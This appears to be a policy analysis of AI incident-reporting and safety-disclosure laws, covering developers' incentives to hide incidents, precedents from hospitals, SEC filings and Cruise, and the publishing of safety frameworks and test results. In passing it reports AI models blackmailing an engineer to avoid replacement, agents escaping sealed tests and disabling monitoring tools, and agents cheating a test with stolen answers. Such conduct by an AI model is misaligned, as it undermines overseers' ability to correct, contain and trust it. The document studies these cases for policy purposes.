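
The chance of exposure, *q*, varies a lot between incidents. If agents break into another company's servers, the victim may well trace them, so *q* could be 80%, and hiding the incident would cost about $81 million. If agents disable a monitoring tool inside their developer's own network, *q* might be 2%. Hiding would then cost about $2 million, and the fine would have to exceed $2.4 billion to make reporting cheaper. Fines can therefore encourage companies to report incidents that outsiders are likely to notice, but they do very little to encourage reporting of internal ones.

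The cost of reporting also depends on what rivals do. Suppose that reports are public, that $30 million of the $50 million is the penalty for being singled out, and that this part shrinks in proportion to the share of rivals that report. If *q* is 35%, hiding costs about $35 million. Reporting costs $50 million if every rival hides its incidents, so the developer hides too, but only $20 million if every rival reports, so the developer reports. Reporting becomes cheaper than hiding once about half of the rivals report. The same law with the same fine could therefore lead to nearly full compliance or almost none, depending on what each developer expects the others to do. This is a reason to enforce a new duty visibly in its first year.

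Authorities can also fine companies less if they confess. Kaplow and Shavell worked out how much less in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (1994). If an offence carries a $100 million fine and the authority catches 20% of offenders, those who hide it pay $20 million on average. The authority can instead charge everyone who confesses just under $20 million. Offenders then do slightly better by confessing, the offence still costs them about as much as before, and the authority no longer has to pay to investigate them.

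Such a discount reduces only the official part of *D*, because customers and injured people don't offer one. The same reasoning supports a lower fine for a late report than for a hidden incident.

Companies do not always calculate like this, as Anthropic showed in October by disclosing incidents that nobody else had noticed.

### Why a developer might prefer not to know

Requiring companies to disclose what they know can discourage them from finding out. Matthews and Postlewaite (1985), in *Quality Testing and Disclosure*, showed that a seller will test its product and disclose the result if disclosure is voluntary, but may not test if disclosure is mandatory. Without a duty to disclose, buyers suspect that a silent seller has tested the product and disliked the result, so the seller may as well test and publish. When disclosure is mandatory, buyers assume that a silent seller has not tested,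 because otherwise it would have had to publish the result, and they treat its product as average.

*Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2010) studies firms that must pay to learn how dangerous their products are. When disclosure is voluntary, a firm can publish good findings and keep quiet about bad ones. When disclosure is mandatory, it has to publish the bad ones too, so the information is worth less to the firm and fewer firms pay for it.

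The earlier market of 1,000 developers, with safety quality spread evenly from 0 to 1, shows how large this effect can be. Without a duty, a sceptical public values a silent developer at 0.414. If one of these developers gathers evidence, it will publish a result above 0.414 and hide a lower one, so its value will average 0.586, a gain of 0.172. Under a public duty that everyone obeys, a developer with evidence would be valued at its true quality, which averages 0.5, and one without evidence would also be valued at 0.5, so it would gain nothing by looking.

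Even under a duty to disclose, firms in Polinsky and Shavell's model gain something from information, because a firm that learns its product is safe can adjust its price and earn more. Real AI developers also need to find faults so they can fix them, since few customers would keep paying for an agent that kept deleting their files. A duty is more likely to discourage optional searches, such as going back through old test runs for escapes that nobody noticed. Anthropic's July review was a search of this kind.

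Polinsky and Shavell conclude that either system can be better for society. A duty to disclose makes firms share more of what they know, but firms learn more when disclosure is voluntary. The choice would not matter to customers if firms had to compensate them for all harm regardless of fault, because customers would then not need to know the risk. That exception has limited use for AI incidents, which often harm outsiders who may not know whose agent was responsible.

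Harsher enforcement may make companies look less hard for safety problems. Dahm, González and Porteiro (2018), in *The Enforcement of Mandatory Disclosure Rules*, model a drug company that decides whether to run a trial and whether to hide side effects from an inspector. In their model, stricter enforcement makes the company hide less but also search less. The best fine can therefore be below the maximum, even though a larger fine would let the authority spend less on inspections.

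In the model, better inspection also makes silence more valuable. If inspectors examine developer B and find nothing, customers think better of B, whether B is safe, unaware of its incidents or good at hiding them. A developer therefore loses more by reporting. Because raising *q* also raises *D*, the simple reporting rule overstates how much inspections help.

An AI developer could avoid learning about incidents by no longer saving the messages its agents send to one another, deleting logs after a month, or running alerts only for kinds of misbehaviour it has seen before. None of these choices would look like concealment, and some would save money.

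A company could also classify events narrowly. An engineer might record an agent's escape as a badly configured test, which is often partly true. Where the reporting deadline depends on what the developer believes, as in New York, a team can delay the deadline by never discussing whether an event qualifies. There is no sign that OpenAI's on-call staff were trying to avoid a report when they let the cybersecurity test continue in June, but a company that wanted to avoid one could make the same decision.

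A third method is to have lawyers run the investigation. If the lawyers commission it in expectation of a lawsuit and hear the findings by phone, a plaintiff can demand little evidence. The company's engineers may then never read a full account of what went wrong. The company still has any duty to report, but officials have less evidence to check its report against.

The AI reporting laws are too new to show whether developers have responded in these ways, but older reporting duties give some idea of what to expect.

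### Harm that hospitals did not report

Some of the best evidence comes from American hospitals, because investigators counted the harm independently. The inspector general of the US health department (HHS OIG) had physicians review the records of 780 Medicare patients who were in hospital in October 2008, and estimated from this sample that medical care had harmed 27% of such patients. It then identified which events state law required hospitals to report, and checked whether the states had received the reports.

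HHS OIG's *Few Adverse Events in Hospitals Were Reported* (2012) found that hospitals had reported three of the 35 events in its sample that state law required them to report. Six of the 32 unreported events had contributed to a patient's death. The hospitals had recorded only one of the 32 in their internal reporting systems, so the inspector general concluded that they had mostly failed to identify events rather than hidden ones they knew about.

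This conclusion is reasonable, but it depends on what "identify" means. Some of the patients whose harm went unreported had needed life-sustaining treatment, so staff knew that something had gone wrong. HHS OIG's *Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm* looked at all harm to the Medicare patients, including events that no state required hospitals to report. The hospitals' internal systems had captured only 14% of these events. For another 61%, administrators said that staff had not seen the event as reportable, often because they considered it an expected side effect. The remaining 25% were events of a kind that staff usually reported but had not reported this time.

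Engineers could make the same mistake. Someone who sees agents try forbidden things every day may come to regard a successful attempt as normal.

The inspector general repeated the exercise with patients discharged in October 2018. According to Fierce Healthcare's *More than half of patient harm events missed by hospital surveillance systems*, 154 hospitals had captured 94 of 266 events, or 35%, and missed 49%. The investigators could not classify the rest. Reviews of medical records had flagged 54% of the captured events and real-time monitoring of patients had flagged 40%, which suggests that hospitals should not rely on staff to volunteer reports. Staff had not considered 46% of the missed events to be harm. HHS OIG's *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events* attributes the missed events to narrow definitions of harm and recommends a common set.

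Hospitals still did not report many of the events they captured. HHS OIG's *Hospitals Reported Few Captured Patient Harm Events to CMS and States* found that hospitals had to report 15 of the 94 events they had captured, but reported only five. In the earlier sample, they had recorded four reportable events and reported three. Both samples are tiny, and the later study counted federal reporting duties and more kinds of hospital record. Even so, better detection alone does not seem to lead to more reports.

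Nursing homes failed to report 43% of the falls that caused a major injury and put a Medicare resident in hospital, according to a September 2025 study listed on HHS OIG's *Adverse Events* page. Medicare publishes fall rates that it calculates from the homes' own reports, so a home that reports every fall looks more dangerous than an equally safe home that reports half of them. A common reporting duty was supposed to stop homes from being singled out for disclosing, but because compliance is poor, the homes that report fully still are.

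### Cyberattacks that companies withheld

The hospital studies mostly found that hospitals were unaware of incidents. Amir, Levi and Livne's study looked for cyberattacks that American public companies deliberately withheld between 2010 and 2015. Customers or the hackers sometimes revealed these attacks. The researchers' summary, *Do Firms Under-Report Information on Cyber-Attacks?* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018), gives the example of Target, which confirmed a breach involving millions of payment cards only after customers and card companies had revealed it.

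Share prices fell about five times as far for withheld attacks as for disclosed ones, at least partly because companies withheld the more severe attacks. The researchers found that the withheld attacks were more severe both by the companies' damage estimates and by an index based on the kind of data, the number of records and the source of the breach. Neither measure uses share prices. Anger at the concealment could also have contributed to the gap.

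The researchers estimate that managers disclose an attack when investors already see a 40% chance that one has happened. This differs from *q*, because investors can suspect an attack that nobody can prove. The estimate is also rough, because it comes from fitting a model to share prices. Still, it supports the idea that companies disclose attacks when they expect the news to come out anyway.

The risk of lawsuits can discourage or encourage disclosure. The researchers think companies stay silent mainly to avoid lawsuits, since almost every disclosed breach leads to one. Yet technology companies, where the researchers consider lawsuits more likely, were more likely to disclose, perhaps because shareholders could sue them for withholding information. A safe harbour that reduced liability for reporting incidents but not for concealing them would make use of both effects. Companies with weaker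 corporate governance and fewer analysts following them disclosed less.

The study cannot count attacks that nobody revealed. Public companies disclosed about 300 attacks in the period, while the telecoms company Verizon reported more than 20,000 data breaches in the American private sector. The difference is weak evidence of hidden attacks, because most private companies have no shareholders to tell and many breaches are trivial.

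In a later study, Amir, Levi and Livne (2019) found that managers were less likely to trade their company's shares before disclosing an attack when state law clearly required them to report it than when the law left them discretion. The study measured trading, not reporting, but the result suggests that managers are more likely to exploit what they know when reporting thresholds are vague.

### The SEC's 2023 cybersecurity rule

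The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates companies whose shares trade in the United States, has since tried a firmer rule. The SEC (2023) said the rule was meant to improve and standardise what companies disclose about cybersecurity. Companies describe material incidents under Item 1.05 of a public form called the 8-K. An incident is material if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important.

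The four-business-day deadline starts when the company itself decides that an incident is material. The company must decide without unreasonable delay, but outsiders cannot easily check how long it took.

The rule got companies to file reports. Greenberg Traurig's *SEC Cybersecurity Disclosure Trends* (2025) counted 41 companies that disclosed incidents on an 8-K since April 2024. Only 15 used Item 1.05, while 26 used Item 8.01, a voluntary entry for "other events". More companies moved to Item 8.01 after the SEC told them in May 2024 to keep Item 1.05 for incidents they had found to be material.

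Those 26 companies disclosed more than the rule required, so they are not evidence of hiding, but they do show how much freedom a common rule can leave. *Cybersecurity Incidents*, a guide from a data vendor, reports that Upbound Group, which leases furniture and electronics, disclosed incidents in 2026 under Item 8.01 as "not material". The guide suggests that companies sometimes use this item to give their own account before a story already circulating spreads further. So two companies with equally bad breaches can file under different items, and the one that admits its breach was material will look worse.

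The rule also gave attackers a new way to threaten companies. In November 2023, a ransomware gang complained to the SEC that the software company MeridianLink had failed to report the gang's attack on it. The rule had not yet taken effect, but the gang understood that a reporting duty makes exposure more damaging for the victim.

Strauss, O'Reilly and colleagues (2025), in *Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure*, judge that the rule worked when combined with strong enforcement. Companies now disclose incidents faster and more comparably, and seem to be putting more resources into security. But the fines have been modest. In October 2024 the SEC fined four technology companies between $990,000 and $4 million each for playing down what hackers had done to them. These fines are closer to California's maximum than to the $150 million in the worked example.

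Enforcement has weakened since then. In 2023 the SEC sued the software company SolarWinds and its security chief for allegedly misleading investors about its defences. It dropped the case on 20 November 2025, according to *SEC Cybersecurity Disclosure Rules 2026 Update* (2026). In a *Joint Petition for Rulemaking* in May 2025, banking groups asked the SEC to abolish the Item 1.05 report.

In April 2026 five trade associations renewed the request. They want the SEC to withdraw both the incident report and the annual cybersecurity disclosures, or else to narrow them and add safe harbours for statements about the future (Gharia, 2026, *Cybersecurity-Focused Regulation S-K Joint Trades Comment Letter*). SIFMA asks for the same relief for foreign companies in *Joint Trades Letter on Reforming Regulation S-K* (2026). In *A Preview of SEC Fall Rulemaking for Public Companies*, the law firm Hunton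 expected the SEC to propose slimmer disclosure rules in fall 2026 and named cybersecurity as a possible topic. Companies were still filing under Item 1.05 in June 2026. A company deciding whether to hide an incident today may reasonably expect less enforcement than it would have in 2024.

Strauss and colleagues nevertheless want a similar entry for AI incidents, covering events such as systematic model failures and errors that force a company to compensate many customers. They collected 7,856 AI-related 8-K filings by 1,741 companies between November 2022 and September 2025, and found that almost all concerned commercial ventures such as partnerships and licensing deals. Companies evidently told investors about AI mostly when the news was good. The proposal would not cover OpenAI and Anthropic while they stayed private, so Strauss and colleagues also want Congress to reverse a 2012 law that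 made it easier for large companies to avoid going public. Anthropic's planned share listing would bring it under the SEC's rules anyway.

### Cruise and the dragged pedestrian

Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, stayed silent under a common reporting duty, and its resulting losses can be partly measured. On the night of 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her in front of a driverless Cruise taxi. The taxi hit her and stopped, then started to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet.

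Cruise's senior staff knew about the dragging by the next morning, when they met officials. They tried to play a video of the whole event, but a bad internet connection interrupted it in some meetings, and they did not mention the dragging aloud. Quinn Emanuel, a law firm Cruise hired to investigate, attributed this to poor leadership and an adversarial attitude to regulators, and did not find that staff had intended to deceive regulators. But Cruise's written crash reports to NHTSA also omitted the dragging.

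California's motor vehicle department learned what had happened from another agency. It suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, three weeks after the crash. Three authorities later penalised Cruise for its incomplete accounts:

| Authority | Penalty |
|---|---|
| California Public Utilities Commission | $112,500 |
| NHTSA | $1.5 million |
| Federal prosecutors, for a false report | $500,000 |

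The official fines for withholding totaled about $2.1 million, which Cruise would not have owed for the crash alone. Its other losses were far larger. Cruise stopped driverless operations nationwide, its chief executive resigned, and it cut about 900 jobs, roughly a quarter of its staff. General Motors stopped funding the taxi business in December 2024, after spending more than $10 billion on it.

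Nobody can say how much of that larger loss came from the withholding. The department cited both unsafe vehicles and misrepresentation in its suspension, and General Motors blamed growing competition and the cost of expanding the business. Still, Cruise would almost certainly have lost less if it had given a full account on 3 October instead of a partial one.

The fines were far too small to explain this. In the reporting rule, *C* was very large because California could take away the permit Cruise needed to operate. The state AI laws rely mainly on fines. The European Commission has a power closer to California's, since it can ask a developer to restrict or withdraw a general-purpose model and fine it for refusing. A developer with most of its customers in Europe would therefore have more reason to report than its rivals.

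### Making incidents harder to miss or hide

If a duty to disclose discourages companies from looking for problems, the obvious remedy is to require them to look as well. Polinsky and Shavell note that a disclosure duty would not have this drawback if the government could perfectly regulate how firms gather information. In practice, the government's testing rules have gaps. American bicycle makers must test brakes with a 150-pound rider but not a heavier one, and mattress makers must test for fire but not for poisonous smoke.

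AI rules would have similar gaps. A regulator could require developers to save every action and message of their agents for a year, raise an alert whenever an agent in a sealed test reaches an outside address, and have a person review each alert within a day. Agents would eventually misbehave in a way that no alert covered. But developers could no longer gain an advantage by monitoring less than the rules required. GovAI's proposal to specify which data developers must preserve is a start, although someone would also have to search that data for incidents.

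Audits can check whether developers search properly for incidents. The hospital studies did this by having physicians read the original records instead of relying on the hospitals' reports. But accreditors, who routinely inspect hospitals, told the inspector general that they examined how hospitals collected reports only when they saw signs of a problem.

The hospital method would be hard to copy exactly because AI incidents are much rarer than medical harm. A sample of 780 patients was enough when care harmed about one patient in four. Anthropic's July review found about two incidents per 100,000 test runs. At that rate, an auditor who read 10,000 runs at random would have only about a one in five chance of finding any. Auditors would have to search all the logs with software, or plant fake incidents and see whether the developer's monitors caught them. Planted incidents would also show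 whether staff classified escapes correctly.

Whistleblowers can reveal incidents that a developer knows about but has not reported. Suppose that 20 employees know about a hidden incident and each has a 1% chance of telling the authorities, independently of the others. The chance that at least one tells is about 18%. If legal protection raised each person's chance to 3.5%, the combined chance would rise to about 51%, which is high enough that the developer in the worked example would report the incident itself. A small increase in each employee's willingness to come forward could therefore have as much effect as a $150 million fine.

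The effect would be smaller if managers responded by telling fewer people. If only five employees knew, the chance would be about 16% even with the protection. California's law also mainly protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, so an ordinary engineer or a contractor who happened to find one might not qualify. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* recommends clear protection for whistleblowers and safe harbours for outside evaluators, who may otherwise fear legal action for testing a company's models.

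GovAI observes that the public learned of recent incidents from developers, but also from independent researchers, government evaluators and companies that AI agents had breached. Better tracing of agents would help outsiders expose more incidents and would place little burden on honest developers.

Insurers could also give developers a reason to investigate. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* recommends that insurers encourage or require a structured forensic report before they settle a major claim. If the insurer required one, a developer claiming $30 million would have to find out what went wrong and write it down. The developer could still forgo the claim and pay for the damage itself if it expected the report to cost it more than $30 million in court.

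## Publishing safety cases and test results

Developers also publish documents before anything has gone wrong, describing the tests they ran on a model, the dangers they found and their reasons for thinking it is safe enough to release. A company that publishes a bad test result can look worse than a rival that publishes nothing, so the level-playing-field argument applies here too.

### What developers publish

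There are four main kinds of document, though companies often combine them:

- A *safety framework* is a company-wide policy. It sets out which dangerous abilities the developer will test for, what results would worry it and what safeguards it would then add. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework* (2025), written for a hypothetical developer, also covers monitoring after release, outside assessors and which managers are responsible for which risks.
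- A *system card* describes one model at release, including its test results and known faults.
- A *risk report* estimates the danger from one kind of harm. In 2025 Anthropic published a pilot report on whether its models might sabotage its work, and judged the risk very low but not negligible. METR reviewed the report and agreed with the conclusion, though not with every argument for it.
- A safety case arranges claims and evidence so that a reader can find the weakest link.

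In June 2026, OpenAI's on-call staff received an alert during a test and let the test continue. A similar incident would undermine a safety case that relied on staff to stop any agent that escaped, even if nobody had been harmed.

### Disclosing a weakness before release

A developer that finds a weakness before release can still fix it, add safeguards or cancel the launch, and it does not have to compensate victims or explain a delay.

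A developer cannot prove that it has had no incidents, but it can publish a good test score. Customers may then wonder why its rivals have not published theirs, and anyone with access to a rival's released model can run the same test on it.

In May 2025, Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4 described a test in which the model worked as an assistant at a fictional company. The model read emails revealing that an engineer was about to replace it and was having an affair. It often threatened to expose the affair, and did so in 84% of runs even when the emails described the replacement as sharing its values. The blackmail made headlines. The next month, Anthropic published results from a similar test of 16 models from several developers. Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash used blackmail in 96% of runs, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and xAI's Grok 3 Beta did so in 80%.

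The early coverage singled out Anthropic for behaviour that its rivals' models shared. Anthropic corrected this without any law, but it could not have searched its rivals' servers for hidden incidents. The bad publicity doesn't seem to have driven many customers away, since Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from about $1 billion at the start of 2025 to more than $5 billion by August, though it might have grown faster without the headlines.

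Publishing a weakness can increase a developer's liability later. Suppose developer A writes in a system card that its agents sometimes ignore instructions to stop, and one of them then ignores such an instruction in a clinic and injures a patient. The patient could quote the card to show that A knew of the danger. California Attorney General Rob Bonta's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the attack on Hugging Face "entirely foreseeable" and points out that OpenAI has been warning about AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade.

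### What the laws require

California and New York require developers to publish safety documents, while the EU Code focuses on what developers send to officials. The table draws on the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) and the European Commission's safety chapter of the Code (2025).

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | EU Code of Practice |
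|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Large developers must publish one that describes how they approach ten topics | Same topics, but "in detail" | Signatories must write one and give it to the AI Office |
| Report on each model | Published by the time of release | Same | Sent to the AI Office by the time of release, with a public summary in some cases |
| Permitted redactions | Trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety, national security and anything another law requires | Same | In the AI Office's copy, only what national security law requires |
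| False statements | Banned, unless made reasonably and in good faith | Same | Under the AI Act, fines for misleading answers to the Commission's requests |
| Maximum fine for breaking one's own framework | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million per violation | No separate fine, but up to 3% of turnover for breaching the AI Act |

The ten topics in the state laws include how a developer tests for catastrophic risk, uses outside assessors, protects unreleased models and responds to critical safety incidents. When a large developer releases a model, it must also summarise its risk assessments, their results and how much outsiders were involved. It can publish this summary in a system card.

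In California and New York, a developer with revenue of $500 million or less only has to publish its website, a way to contact it, and the model's release date, supported languages, forms of output, intended uses and any restrictions on those uses. None of these items would reveal a failed safety test.

A developer that redacts something must describe what it removed and why, as far as it can without revealing the secret, and must keep the full version for five years. An investigator can later check whether the developer hid an embarrassing test result by calling it a trade secret, but customers have to trust the developer's explanation.

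SB 53 largely lets developers choose their methods. Its opening findings call for "mandatory, standardized, and objective reporting". But *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, explains that the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards" for these disclosures. Developers only have to explain whether and how they deal with catastrophic risks. The law encourages but does not require them to match the industry's best practices.

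A large developer must summarise the assessments it carries out under its own framework, so two developers can obey the same law and publish very different amounts. If developer A's framework promises ten tests and developer B's promises two, A has to report on ten and B on two. If each test has a 20% chance of producing an embarrassing result, independently of the others, A has an 89% chance of having at least one to report, compared with 36% for B. The developer that promises more tests is more likely to get bad headlines, even if its model is no more dangerous.

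The state laws also require these public reports only for models that developers make available to others, so the unreleased prototype that helped attack Hugging Face would not have needed a system card. According to the committee's analysis, an earlier version of SB 53 would have made assessments of the risks from internal use public, but lawmakers changed this to confidential summaries.

The EU Code requires much more detail. A signatory must explain in its report why a model's risks are acceptable, including its safety margins and the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would fail. This is close to a safety case. If one of those conditions occurs and materially undermines the justification, the signatory must update the report. A serious incident or near miss involving "a similar model" can also trigger an update, so a developer that knows about an incident with a rival's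 model could have to reconsider its own.

Most of this information goes to officials. The Future of Life Institute explains that the Code also includes a standard form for basic facts about each model, such as its data and energy use. Developers keep the form for at least ten years and give it to the AI Office on request. European officials can therefore compare developers using much better information than the public has. As with confidential incident reports, this stops officials from singling out a candid developer, but customers still can.

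### When a promise becomes evidence

Publishing a framework creates a new kind of disclosure penalty, because a developer can break its own promises. Suppose developer A promises that a person will review every safety alert within 24 hours, while developer B promises "appropriate monitoring". Each gets 1,000 alerts in a year. A reviews 970 on time and B reviews 500. A has broken its promise 30 times, while B has not clearly broken its promise, even though it reviewed far fewer alerts.

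A has broken its promise 30 times. If a court counted each late review as a violation, California could seek up to $30 million. B monitors far less carefully but has not clearly broken any promise. SB 53's good-faith exception may not help A, because it protects statements that turn out to be false rather than failures to follow a framework. A's lawyers would probably advise it to promise "appropriate monitoring", as B did.

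If the law itself required a review within 24 hours, A would have 30 violations and B would have 500. Requiring all companies to make the same minimum promise would remove much of the penalty for making a precise one, but merely requiring them all to publish a promise does not remove it. A company that promised more than the minimum would still take on extra risk.

In February 2026, about five weeks after SB 53 took effect, a watchdog called the Midas Project made the first public accusation that a company had broken the law. It accused OpenAI of releasing its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that OpenAI had promised in its framework. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, reports that GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model OpenAI had rated "high" risk for cybersecurity. The framework required models with that rating to have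 measures to stop them from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding their abilities.

OpenAI replied that it needed those measures only if the model could also work independently for long periods, and that GPT-5.3-Codex could not. It conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified the point in the model's safety report. It had no definitive way to measure this ability, so it relied on indirect tests and expert judgement. Nathan Calvin of Encode, one of the groups that sponsored SB 53, said the wording didn't look ambiguous to him. The Midas Project said OpenAI should have clarified any ambiguity before the release. The attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

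This dispute arose partly because OpenAI was candid about the model's risk. If it had given the model a lower rating, the Midas Project could not have argued that the "high" rating triggered extra safeguards. OpenAI could also defend itself by citing the ambiguity in its framework, which it could not have done if the framework had been clearer. Developers therefore have reason to make their future risk ratings and frameworks less informative.

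A developer can also change a commitment in its safety framework rather than break it. SB 53 lets large developers do this if they publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. Some frameworks already allow for exceptions. In April 2025 OpenAI wrote that it might adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, though it said it would acknowledge the change publicly. A developer with such a clause can relax its own safeguards in response to a less careful rival without violating its framework.

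California's November lawsuit, which accuses OpenAI of misleading the public, relies on broader promises of robust monitoring and secure test environments. Bonta also alleges that OpenAI broke its own "internal policies". Unlike a published framework, an internal policy cannot mislead customers who have never seen it, but it can help show that the company's public assurances were untrue. A company that writes strict rules for its staff therefore gives a plaintiff a standard to measure it against, which a company with no rules avoids.

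The suit cites California's unfair-competition law, which is much older than SB 53 and has no similar exception for false statements made in good faith. SB 53 adds to developers' duties under other laws, so a developer can obey its reporting rules and still face a deception claim.

Vague promises give only partial legal protection. Courts often treat general boasts as sales talk, and the word "robust" may be too vague to prove false. But Bonta also says OpenAI promised constant oversight, which investigators can check against logs and work schedules. He has also brought a public-nuisance claim, according to Smalley. Such a claim is about dangerous conduct, so it does not depend on what the company promised. Vague promises also do little to reassure a bank or a hospital choosing a supplier.

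Companies' warnings about AI can also be used as evidence against them. On 12 November four advocacy groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX under the same unfair-competition law. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) states that the companies "have been frank" about the dangers and quotes their leaders at length. It cites a 2025 estimate by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, of a roughly 25% chance that AI's future will go very badly. It also cites a warning in Anthropic's share-offering documents that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

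The plaintiffs used the warning to investors even though it was mandatory. They sued Meta as well as Anthropic, although the remarks they quote from Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, are much milder than Amodei's. Zuckerberg's restraint may still give the plaintiffs less to quote at trial.

### Whether disclosure has become more equal

Before the state laws took effect, some developers released major models without system cards. Google published one for Gemini 2.5 Pro about three weeks after making the model available in March 2025. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April without one, saying it was not a frontier model. xAI launched Grok 4 in July and published its card in August. Because journalists had no card to read on launch day, these companies had less to explain to them than Anthropic, which published a card with its May release.

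Since January 2026, California has required frontier developers to publish a report when they release a new frontier model in the state. This removes the advantage of publishing nothing, but companies can still benefit from publishing little, because the law lets them choose their own tests and summarise the results.

Two indices show how unequal disclosure was beforehand. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, from researchers at Stanford and other universities, scores companies out of 100 for what they reveal about their models. The average fell from 58 in 2024 to about 40 in 2025, but the researchers had changed both the questions and which companies they scored, so disclosure may not have fallen that much. IBM scored 95 in 2025, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index, which grades safety practices as well as disclosure, gave Anthropic and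 OpenAI a C+ in December 2025, and xAI and Meta a D.

These scores predate the state laws, so they are a baseline but cannot show the laws' effect. In 2026 the trade publication Forkast reported that the AI Safety Index had warned of frontier developers quietly retreating from their safety commitments. Companies might be making their promises vaguer because the promises are now binding, but competition could have the same effect. Without comparable scores for the same companies before and after January 2026, the warning is weak evidence either way.

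Even if companies' scores converged, they might not be more open overall. Suppose a law raised the least open company's score from 14 to 40, while fear of lawsuits lowered the most open company's from 95 to 60. The gap between them would shrink from 81 points to 20, so the more open company would stand out less, partly because it had become less candid. Their average score would fall from 54.5 to 50.

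The indices also measure many things that the laws do not require. A company could describe its catastrophic-risk tests fully and still score badly because it kept its training data secret. A better measure of these laws would check the same few items in every system card, such as whether the developer reported how often its model deceived people in tests and how many times it ran those tests.

### Standard tests and outside checks

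Standard tests would let readers make that comparison. Forkast reports that GPT-5.6 Sol completed a 32-step attack on a corporate network in seven of ten attempts, while its predecessor, GPT-5.5, succeeded in two of ten. The samples are small, but readers can see the change because both models took the same test. If every developer had to run it, readers could at least see a company's worrying score beside its rivals' scores.

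Developers would also all have to run a given test the same number of times. A model that misbehaves in 2% of runs has about a 36% chance of showing no misbehavior in 50 runs, but almost no chance of showing none in 1,000. Without a fixed number, a developer could get a clean result by stopping early.

Officials need some of the raw results as well. Under the EU Code, a developer must provide at least five random samples of a model's inputs and outputs from each relevant test. Five samples are enough to show what the test involved, but too few to check for rare behaviour. If 2% of the runs went wrong, there would be about a one in ten chance that the samples included any of them. The Code partly makes up for this by requiring developers to include runs that materially affected their view of a risk, and to provide more random samples if the AI Office asks.

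Fixed formats may encourage companies to fill in the form instead of thinking about the danger. This happened with the safety case that BAE Systems helped to prepare for the Royal Air Force's Nimrod aircraft. In 2006 a Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that BAE had left about 40% of the hazards open and another 30% unclassified. The people responsible had assumed that an aircraft with a 30-year record must be safe, so the safety case became a paper exercise and missed the design faults that probably caused the fire. Haddon-Cave proposed calling such documents "risk cases", so that their writers would start by looking for dangers.

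AI developers could repeat this mistake if they chose a release date first and wrote the safety case afterwards. The EU Code helps guard against this by requiring developers to state when their justification would fail. This makes them think about how their justification could be wrong, and officials can easily spot an empty answer.

Developers can also train models to pass fixed tests. The models can cheat too, as OpenAI's agents did when they tried to pass their cybersecurity test with stolen answers. A regulator could reduce the problem by keeping some versions of a test secret and replacing them regularly. It could combine a few such tests with a section where each developer has to explain the dangers that the tests do not cover. The tests would allow comparison between developers, and the explanations could include risks that nobody had thought of when writing the form.

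Such requirements could cost small companies proportionately more. When OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, an expert told Fortune (2026) that a stronger law could help the company keep its lead by hindering competitors. If testing and documenting a model cost $5 million, that would be 1% of annual revenue for a company with $500 million, but 0.025% for one with $20 billion. Government-run tests or lighter rules for less capable models would reduce large companies' advantage.

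Outside verification matters more than the format, because a standard form can contain false or selective answers. But lawmakers in California and New York removed the strongest checks. California dropped a requirement for independent audits that would have begun in 2030. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) describes a version of New York's law that required annual independent audits with published summaries, but according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations*, the final law omits them. Both states require a large developer to disclose how much outside evaluators took part in assessing a model, but it can lawfully answer that none did. Under the stricter EU Code, a developer that used no independent evaluator must justify that decision.

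Singer, Ziosi and colleagues describe SB 53 as a "trust but verify" law, under which companies design their own precautions and government bodies check their claims. They argue that California needs to strengthen its system for evaluating models. The state may struggle to find enough independent experts. One of the report's writers has since joined California's emergency services office, and another has joined Anthropic.

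New York's oversight office has the power to add requirements, and it could use that power to specify a few tests that every large developer must run and how to report the results. It could also require these developers to publish an outside evaluator's opinion. A developer that reported a high rate of deception in its model would then be less likely to stand out merely because it had run the test.
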